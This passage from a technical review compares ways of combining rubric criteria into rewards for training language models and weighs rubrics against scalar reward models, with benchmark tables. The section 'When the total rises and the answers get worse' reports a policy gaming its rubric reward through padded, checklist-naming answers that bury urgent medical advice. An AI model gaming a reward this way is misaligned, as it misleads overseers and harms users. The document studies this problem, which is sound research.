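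The choice of rule may matter little for scoring existing answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) keeps the criteria and verdicts fixed and varies only the weighting and nesting. None of the variants consistently improved evaluation accuracy, and the paper concludes that criterion design matters more. Training is a harder test of the rule because the policy adapts its answers to whatever the rule rewards.

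### Equal weights, unequal influence

A weighted sum may not give each criterion the influence its weight suggests. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, the grader scores each criterion with the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so a score above zero means the answer probably meets the criterion. The paper defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the grader, on a dataset with a true label for every criterion, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the average therefore has about 2.5 times the influence of one whose gain is one standard deviation below, even if their weights are equal.

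The difference between two answers' rewards splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

$K$ is the number of criteria, $\Delta_k$ is the gain of criterion $k$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ is the number of criteria it meets. The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the difference between the grader's score and its average score for answers with the same $Y_{ik}$.

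Suppose three of the Lisbon criteria, covering travel times, prices and stairs, have equal weights. Travel times are easy to detect, and the grader scores them with high confidence, but it scores the other two with lower confidence.

| Criterion | Score if met | Score if unmet | Gain | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Step-free | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
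| Travel times | 8 | −8 | 16 | −8 | 8 |
| Average | | | 8 | −1.33 | 1.33 |

Plan A meets two criteria and plan B meets one, so the base signal favors A by 8/3, or 2.67. The imbalance term is (−4 − 4 − 8)/3, or −5.33. There are no residuals, so plan B wins by 2.67 even though the grader judged every criterion correctly. If plan A had met the budget and travel-time criteria and plan B only the step-free one, the imbalance term would have doubled A's lead from 2.67 to 5.33.

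The effect shows up in real rankings, where Mistral-7B's scores put 99.00% of pairs in the right order when the imbalance favored the better answer, but only 86.44% when it favored the worse one. Rescaling each criterion with the true labels, so that unmet answers average 0 and met ones average 1, lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. After rescaling, a two-point error becomes 0.5 on the budget criterion but 0.125 on travel times.

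Their own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead:

1. Sort all the scores in an answer group, across answers and criteria.
2. Split them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves the scores closest to their cluster's median.
3. Raise every score below the low median to that median, and lower every score above the high median to that one.
4. Average the results as usual.

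In the example, the clusters are −8, −2, −2 and 2, 2, 8, with medians of −2 and 2. After clipping, plan A averages 0.67 and plan B −0.67, so the order is right. The method needs no true labels. The table shows the share of groups ranked entirely correctly. A tie between answers that meet different numbers of criteria counts as an error, which is why yes/no verdicts do so badly.

| Scores that the rule averages | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
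|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Yes/no | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Clipped | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Replacing the grader helped far more than clipping did. On a separate test set, clipping raised Mistral-7B's result from 75.8% to 80.2% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 81.6% to 81.0%. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses the noise itself by separating stable differences between answers on each criterion from the grader's inconsistency about a single answer.

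In training, clipping made a larger difference. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds. Its score on WritingBench rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. Probabilities ranked answers no better than raw scores in most of the comparisons above, yet training on them produced a better policy. The size of the reward gaps between answers probably matters as well as the order of the answers, since one extreme score can dominate the advantages computed for a group. The paper reports no training run with plain yes/no verdicts, the usual choice in rubric studies.

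### When the total rises and the answers get worse

Clipping brings the reward closer to the number of criteria met, but that number can be a poor target. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts as the reward, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage uses the benchmark's criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never included, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

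Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

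The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring. It agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65), though less well on complex responses. The trained model's decline also appeared in blind comparisons without a rubric, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The rows marked "same criteria" leave their wording untouched.

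| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
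| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and replacing the separate verdicts with one rating recovered 38%. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing. Tripling the weight of critical criteria also recovered almost nothing, so heavier weights do little to prevent this problem. The drift penalty preserved appropriateness mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

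Adding a single criterion, which requires the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered nearly as much as grouping did, so the paper's claim that only aggregation affects the collapse is too strong. The researchers set this result aside because the criterion nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria, but it still suggests that the original rubrics were incomplete as well as badly combined. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model.

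The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them to see what each rule rewards. The numbers are changes in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric | One rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
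| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer can drop its most important advice, mention one more item from the checklist, and come out ahead. Grouping removes most of the benefit of the extra mention. Suppose a group holds a share $v$ of the rubric's total weight and earns it only when all its criteria hold. If the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_j$ for criterion $j$, then raising the probability of criterion $i$ increases the expected reward at the rate

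$$v \prod_{j \neq i} p_j,$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group.

In a group of three equally weighted criteria, improving on one is worth 0.54 times as much as under a plain sum if the policy meets the other two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 2.43 times as much if both probabilities are 0.9. The rule therefore favors completing a nearly finished group over meeting isolated criteria across groups. However, the policy gains little from keeping what it got right in a group it already fails, which may be why deleting the key advice lowers the score so little even here.

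ProRubric sorts 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with what would make an answer fail, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a policy can offset a low score in one group with a high score in another. Merging all the criteria into a single group prevents this, but the answers within about two thirds of the sets of answers then received identical rewards, and coverage fell to 33.5.

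The pattern varies with the subject. On a broader measure of appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping or jointly rating the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria seems to have mattered more there. The science result also depends on what one values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's longer, more complete answers in 262 of 300 blind comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's.

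### Making some criteria essential

A gate stops high scores on other criteria from making up for certain faults. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each criterion essential or additional and score it between 0 and 1. An answer gets a reward of zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum. If budget and access were essential, the Lisbon plan with stairs would get 0 points instead of 7.

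Giving zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion makes the main reason for a low reward easy to see, but it also creates ties. A plan that fails only on access scores the same as one that fails everything, so if every plan in a group has stairs, the policy learns nothing from that group. Grading errors also have a larger effect. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, independently of one another. With four essential criteria, a perfect answer gets zero 19% of the time, whereas with a sum it would lose 5% of its points on average.

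Yu and colleagues also stretch scores that are close together before they apply the gate. If one answer copies a text with one mistake and another with ten, both may score above 0.9, and stretching widens the gap between them. When every answer in the group passes a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest 1. By their formulas, whether an answer passes the gate then depends on the other answers in its group, so an answer that is 98% right on two essential criteria can get zero because another was 99% right on both.

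They trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on three datasets. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward that checked only the final answer. The gain comes from the whole system, which also grades intermediate steps and uses programs wherever it can, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the gate alone.

*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, uses a milder version. Violating a strict criterion gives the whole dimension it belongs to a penalty score, but the other dimensions still count. Programs check almost all the criteria, so strictness is less risky than it would be with an unreliable judge.

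### Linking criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn much for citing evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, record such links in a graph that a language model draws up once for each prompt. Their method, GEAR, then adjusts the grader's score $p_i$ for each criterion:

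$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The parents are the criteria on which criterion $i$ depends, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s score that remains if parent $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. If an answer scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for its use of evidence, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.40. The evidence score would stay at 0.9 in a plain sum and drop to 0 under a hard gate.

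Lv and colleagues trained two policies with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The structure of the graph matters. On the medical benchmark, randomly rewiring its links gave slightly worse results than a plain sum. However, much of the benefit doesn't require the formula, since writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and using a plain sum gave a little over half of GEAR's gain.

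Grouped criteria succeeded in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* although the hard gate failed, probably because the two rules use the grader differently. Lv and colleagues' gate multiplies separate verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model, so wrongly failing a parent criterion removes the credit for every criterion below it. With grouped criteria, a judge reads the whole group and gives one verdict, so it can overlook a trivial omission. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the medical results don't show that strictness itself helps.

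GEAR is harder to inspect than a sum, because a low reward may come from a criterion two links away. It also depends on the graph having the right links. Two people checked 180 links and found 92% valid, but this check couldn't reveal missing links. GEAR can only lower a criterion's score, so it can't represent cases where either of two remedies would be enough.

### Inferring quality from the pattern

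*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* treats a rubric like an exam and estimates the quality that best explains an answer's results. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets it with probability

$$P(\text{meets } j) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts both parameters from the prompt and the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of $z$, given all the verdicts and a bell-shaped prior around zero.

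For three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, equal discriminations of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the rule separates answers that a count would tie:

| Easy | Medium | Hard | Criteria met | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | unmet | 2 | 0.34 |
| unmet | met | met | 2 | 0.25 |
| unmet | unmet | met | 1 | −0.25 |
| met | unmet | unmet | 1 | −0.34 |

The most surprising verdicts should count most toward the combined score. Failing an easy criterion is more surprising than passing a hard one if the answer is fairly good, but less surprising if the answer is weak. An answer that meets every criterion another answer meets, plus at least one more, always scores higher.

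Across 12 combinations of dataset and policy, the method left between 2% and 58% fewer tied pairs than the weighted sum. It raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over standard rubric training with Qwen3.5-4B, but made almost no difference with two other policies (−0.2 and +0.1). Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences could easily be chance. The method more clearly reduces the amount of judging needed. By choosing the most informative criteria for each group of answers, it scored within 0.1 points of standard training while judging only half the criteria.

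The method's sensitivity to grading errors depends on the kind of error. When the researchers corrupted verdicts on only some of the criteria, its advantages stayed closer to their error-free values than those of a plain count did. When errors affected all criteria evenly, or the grader was lenient towards long answers, the plain count did slightly better. The weakness with lenient graders matters because language-model judges commonly favour long answers.

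The method assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. This assumption fits a science question better than the Lisbon plan, where a low price doesn't predict whether there are stairs. The method also ignores the weights that the rubric's author assigned. It would treat a safety requirement that most answers miss as difficult, so failing it would lower the reward only a little.

### Leaving the combination to the judge

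Implicit aggregation lets the judge weigh the criteria case by case, so it can treat a missed emergency as decisive in one case and a missing detail as trivial in another. The judge's rating can also reflect faults that the rubric doesn't mention. In the editing test, the needless high-risk test lowered the rating by 4.5 points although no criterion forbade it. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with Qwen3-8B, appropriateness reached 47.6 with one rating, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

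In that study, the judge used for the weighted sum also read the whole rubric at once, but it returned a separate verdict for each criterion. Giving the judge the full rubric was therefore not enough to prevent the collapse. The improvement came from letting the judge combine the criteria itself. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding from evaluation, where judges with detailed rubrics did better on tasks that require completeness if they rated the answer as a whole. Checking items one by one can make it harder to notice that something is missing from the answer overall.

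The same freedom brings back some problems that rubrics were meant to solve. A judge's good impression of an answer on one criterion can influence its scores on the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time for this reason. Answers of similar quality also often tie on a ten-point scale, and nobody can recompute the rating from separate verdicts to check whether the judge applied the weights correctly.

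Separate verdicts also show where a grader is unreliable. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), judges recognized 70% of brief answers but only 14% of verbose ones, a gap that an overall score would have hidden. A developer who trains on a single rating can still collect separate verdicts on a sample of answers, and would probably want to if the answers started getting longer.

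## Which is better at predicting the answer people prefer?

The simplest way to compare a rubric with a scalar reward model is to test both on answers that people have already ranked, which requires no training run. Neither is consistently better. Trained reward models beat a simple checklist on most categories of one benchmark, but a more elaborate rubric system with a much larger judge beats the best open reward models on other benchmarks.

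### What a preference benchmark measures

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of prompts with two answers each, one labeled as better. A reward's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Guessing would give 50%. The prompts fall into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. RewardBench 2 is harder because most of its prompts come with one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing gives 25%. One of its categories, Precise IF, tests whether a reward gives lower scores to answers that violate exact instructions, such as a word limit.

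A ranking counts as correct if it matches the label for that pair, even if the reward is based on the wrong features. A reward model that simply scores longer answers higher will be correct whenever the better answer is also the longer one, which is why another benchmark, RM-Bench, includes pairs where the better answer is shorter or plainer. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. And because the benchmark's answers usually come from other models, high accuracy may not carry over to the policy's own answers, especially if they are all good. For instance, the prompt-only rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* were much less accurate on strong answers than on weak ones.

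### A checklist against two trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports RewardBench accuracy for its checklist scores and for the two reward models it uses as baselines.

| Reward | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklist | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

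The checklist beats ArmoRM on Chat Hard and loses every other comparison in the table. On the easier Chat category, it scores 90.0 to ArmoRM's 96.9. The checklist's grader has 72 billion parameters, so these losses can't be due to its being the smaller model.

The checklist does worst on safety, where it picks the wrong answer about four times as often as Skywork. This is probably because its criteria come from the instruction. If a user asks for a phishing email, a checklist based on that request may require the email to be convincing, and a refusal would fail. The Apple researchers say their method isn't meant to replace safety training.

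The model also wrote the checklists in this test without seeing any answers, whereas the researchers used candidate-based checklists for training. The table may therefore understate how well the training checklists rank answers.

### A rubric written for each pair

The strongest ranking results for rubrics come from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, a paper from Alibaba. Their judge is an ordinary language model that writes a new rubric for every pair of answers. It follows a "meta-rubric", a fixed text that explains how to write criteria, which ones to prioritize and which faults are unacceptable. The judge works in four steps:

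1. It reads the request and both answers and lists the important differences.
2. It turns these differences into weighted criteria for this pair.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to 2 if it is much better.
4. A program computes the weighted average of these verdicts.

Suppose one Lisbon plan is much better on step-free access (weight 3, verdict 2) but slightly worse on travel times (weight 2, verdict −1). Its score is (6 − 2)/5, or 0.8, so it wins. In the benchmark tests, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and accepted a preference only if the two results matched.

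The researchers fit the meta-rubric to human preferences, although they didn't train the judge. Experts wrote the first version, and a second language model proposed edits. In each round, the researchers tested 32 versions on about 2,000 pairs with human labels and kept the four that agreed with the labels most often. None of these pairs came from the benchmarks.

The table compares the system with two reward models from the newer Skywork-V2 series. PPE is a benchmark of human preferences, and the table covers only its Chinese prompts. JudgeBench tests judges on difficult reasoning.

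| Reward | RewardBench 2 | PPE | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Rubric for each pair, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |
| Rubric for each pair, Qwen3-235B | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Same system, scoring each answer separately, Qwen3-235B | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |

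The paper reports an average of 84.3 for the best reward model, although the model's four scores average 84.1. Either way, the rubric system leads by about five points.

That lead requires much more computation. The large judge has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of which are active for each token, and it writes out differences, criteria and verdicts. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and only reads each answer and returns a number. When Jia and colleagues used their system to train a policy, the judge ran on 128 GPUs and scoring took 45% of the time. However, the reward models need far more preference data. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs.

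When the rubric system and the scalar reward model both use Qwen3-8B, the rubric system still scores five points higher on average, but it scores lower on RewardBench 2 and PPE. Its accuracy on Precise IF is only 26.9%. It also scores 1.5 points below the Llama-based Skywork model, which is about the same size, so which approach is better at 8 billion parameters depends on the choice of reward model.

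The rubric system's biggest lead is on JudgeBench. A language-model judge can work through a problem before it decides, while a scalar reward model has to score the answer in a single pass. A judge could also do this without a rubric, but the paper's main results don't include the same judge working without one, so we can't tell from them how much of the lead comes from the rubric.

Jia and colleagues' tests suggest that the judge's accuracy also depends heavily on seeing both answers. When the judge wrote its criteria from the request alone, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.2% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.3% to 75.5% on PPE. When it scored each answer separately, as a reward model does, it was less accurate than the much smaller Llama-based Skywork model on PPE and RM-Bench. As with *CDRRM*, however, a judge that sees both answers can choose criteria to match a preference it has already formed,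 and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The other is that the system was fitted to human labels. With the experts' original meta-rubric, it scored 85.4% on RewardBench 2, barely ahead of the best reward model, and 74.6% on PPE, five points behind it. Much of the advantage therefore came from preference data, although 2,000 labels is very few compared with 26 million. For PPE, experts also adapted the meta-rubric using additional preference data, which added 1.4 points. The researchers used language-model judges, along with human review, to identify wrong labels in PPE, which could favor a reward that is itself a language-model judge.

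### Judges trained to use rubrics

The trained rubric writers and judges from *OpenRubrics* and its successor averaged 70.1% and 74.8%, and also beat other judges of similar size. Liu and colleagues report that the best of those averaged 61.7%. But the other judges are all language models that write out a judgment, so the results don't show whether the rubric judges would beat a scalar reward model.

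Two of the ten benchmarks also suit rubrics unusually well. In both, Liu and colleagues paired an answer that met every constraint in the request with one from the same model that broke some of them, and rubrics are good at checking a list of constraints.

Small differences on a single benchmark deserve little weight. Both papers tested an untrained Qwen3-8B as rubric writer and judge. On FollowBench, it scored 71.3% in the first paper and 63.0% in the second. On Precise IF, it scored 8.1% in the first and 21.9% in the second. Its average scores were much closer, at 57.7% and 58.9%.

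Xu and colleagues compare their judge with scalar reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, which covers genres such as fiction, poetry and advertising. None of the judges or reward models had trained on this kind of data.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained rubric writer and judge, 8 billion parameters each | 63.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus, prompted as a judge | 61.0% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% |
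| Skywork, Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% |

The two reward models do about as well as guessing, which suggests that what they learned from general preferences transfers poorly to creative writing. They are older than the Skywork-V2 models, so newer reward models might do better. The rubric judge's lead over Claude 4 Opus is small, and even the best method is wrong on more than a third of the pairs.

Scalar reward models do have one practical advantage over judges that compare two answers. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. Xu and colleagues found that RRM-7B, a judge that compares answers without one of their rubrics, assessed 75.8% of the pairs in one benchmark correctly with the answers in one order but only 29.6% with the order reversed. Their own judge, which saw the answers in random order during training, varied in accuracy by an average of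 only 1.3 points across three ways of ordering the answers.

### The same judge with and without a rubric

Keeping the judge the same gives a cleaner measure of what a rubric adds. Gunjal and colleagues did this with judges of several sizes on about 3,000 medical prompts from HealthBench. For each prompt, they paired a practitioner-approved answer with a version edited to be worse. The judges rated both answers from 1 to 10, either with a rubric or with only the prompt and the answer. The rubric improved accuracy at every size and helped the smallest judges most, narrowing the gap between them and the larger ones.

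A language model had written the rubrics using reference answers, and part of this improvement came from facts the rubrics contained. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less but were still better than no rubric. Even those rubrics could give a small judge medical knowledge it lacks.

The edited answers may also make rubrics look better than they would on ordinary pairs. If an edit removes a warning about a drug interaction, a criterion that checks for the warning is enough to decide between the two answers. Two answers written independently usually differ in many ways, and a judge has to decide which differences matter most. The experiment did not include a scalar reward model.

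*OpenRubrics* makes a similar comparison on a wider range of prompts. As a judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had an average accuracy of 64.9% without a rubric and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini. About 70% of this gain came from two categories of RewardBench 2, including Precise IF, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On RewardBench's Chat category, the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. Rubrics therefore seem most useful when a request contains exact requirements that a judge might overlook, and they can distract the judge when there are none.

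### Why the better ranker can be the worse teacher

In the checklist paper, the reward models ranked answers better than the checklist on most of RewardBench but were generally worse for training the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. Training depends on the reward variance, which measures how widely the reward spreads out the policy's own answers to a prompt:

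$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The paper proves that if this variance is low, training raises the reward slowly, no matter how accurate the reward is. The simplest case shows why. Suppose the policy chooses among a fixed set of answers and has one adjustable parameter, a logit, for each. The gradient, which tells training how to change the parameters, then has the component $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$ for answer $y$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Since no probability exceeds 1, the squared length of the gradient can't exceed the variance:

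$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \operatorname{Var}[r]$$

So if all the rewards are nearly equal, the gradient is nearly zero. The next table compares two rewards on four answers that the policy writes with equal probability.

| | True quality | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Answer 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
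| Answer 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Reward A would score higher on a preference benchmark. But a small training step of the same size raises true quality 16 times as much with reward B, because B's larger gaps outweigh its one mistake.

GRPO changes this result because it removes the scale of the rewards. Reward A then improves the policy 1.25 times as fast as reward B. But this helps only if the small gaps between A's scores are reliable. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, A would put neighboring answers in the right order only about 64% of the time.

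Reward variance also can't fully explain the checklist result, because the Apple researchers trained with DPO, which ignores the size of the gap between two scores. They used the gaps to select pairs, but kept the same share of pairs for every reward, so shrinking all of a reward model's scores would not have changed the training. A more likely explanation is that ranking RewardBench's answers is a different task from ranking two answers by the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The better checklists used in training may also have helped.

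*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also shows that the same reward can work well for one policy and poorly for another, because reward variance depends on the answers each policy writes. A rubric that gives a weak policy's answers different scores may give all of a strong policy's answers full marks, so its reward variance for the strong policy is zero even if its benchmark accuracy is high. A scalar reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but the small differences between its scores may be mostly noise. A benchmark that ranks rewards without reference to a policy can't detect either problem. To detect them, a developer would have to score several answers from the policy itself and have people rank some of them.

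## Which kind of reward trains the better chatbot?

In most published comparisons, training with rubrics produces a better chatbot than training with a scalar reward model. Chatbots trained with rubrics tend to follow detailed instructions better and score higher on medical questions. In everyday chat, those trained with a good scalar reward model do about as well, and sometimes better.

The table lists five studies that compare policies trained with a rubric to those trained with one overall score. The last column gives the number for the best overall-score reward first, then the number for the best rubric.

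| Study | Policy and training | Overall score from | Rubric grader | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | Skywork (27B), ArmoRM (8B) or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a holistic judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, plus small programs | Programs and language models | InFoBench 83.5 / 84.1; chat average 47.9 / 44.1 |
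| Liu and colleagues, *OpenRubrics* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | Skywork, ArmoRM | Trained Qwen3-8B | Programs and language models | Chat average 47.9 / 48.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO | Bradley–Terry model built on Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1's preferences; HealthBench | Win rate 30.7% / 34.4%; HealthBench 0.304 / 0.351 |
| Jia and colleagues | In-house model, variant of GRPO | Scalar reward model | Qwen3-235B | Five public benchmarks | Average 68.4 / 71.3 |
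| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | GPT-4o-mini as a holistic judge, with or without a reference answer | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | 31.7% / 35.9% |

### Against trained reward models

The Apple researchers took their instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used each reward in turn to choose the answers for DPO. Liu and colleagues later trained the same policy with the rubric writer and judge from *OpenRubrics*. They copied most of the other scores from the Apple paper instead of repeating the runs.

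IFEval uses programs to check exact rules, such as a word limit. InFoBench and FollowBench break each instruction into requirements, and the FollowBench column counts only answers that meet all of them. The last four columns come from the two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. "Adjusted" means corrected for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

| Reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted |
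|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Holistic judge, 72B | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Checklist, same judge | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| *OpenRubrics* writer and judge | 79.5 | 83.0 | – | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 41.3 |

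In the Apple paper, the checklist was the only reward that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Skywork raised scores on three and lowered them on the other two, IFEval and FollowBench.

Part of Skywork's loss on IFEval looks superficial. The benchmark has a strict score and a loose one, which allows for minor clean-up of the answer. Training with Skywork lowered the share of prompts with every rule satisfied from 72.5% to 68.0% under strict scoring, but raised it from 75.0% to 75.8% under loose scoring. The policy probably learned to add text or formatting that broke rules it otherwise followed.

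The difference on FollowBench is largest for content constraints, which narrow down what an open question is asking. For example, a user might ask how recent economic data could affect the Federal Reserve's next decision, and add that the answer should consider inflation. The starting model met all constraints of this kind 60.0% of the time. Checklist training raised the figure to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. This result fits the researchers' suggestion that a checklist teaches the policy to attend to the whole instruction.

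On the chat benchmarks, Skywork beats the checklist on all four scores. Its largest lead is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval (44.8 to 36.2). Adjusting for length reduces that lead to 4.4 points, so longer answers may account for about half of it. ArmoRM also beats the checklist on AlpacaEval, although it has a ninth as many parameters as the checklist's grader. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following instructions but not for chat in general.

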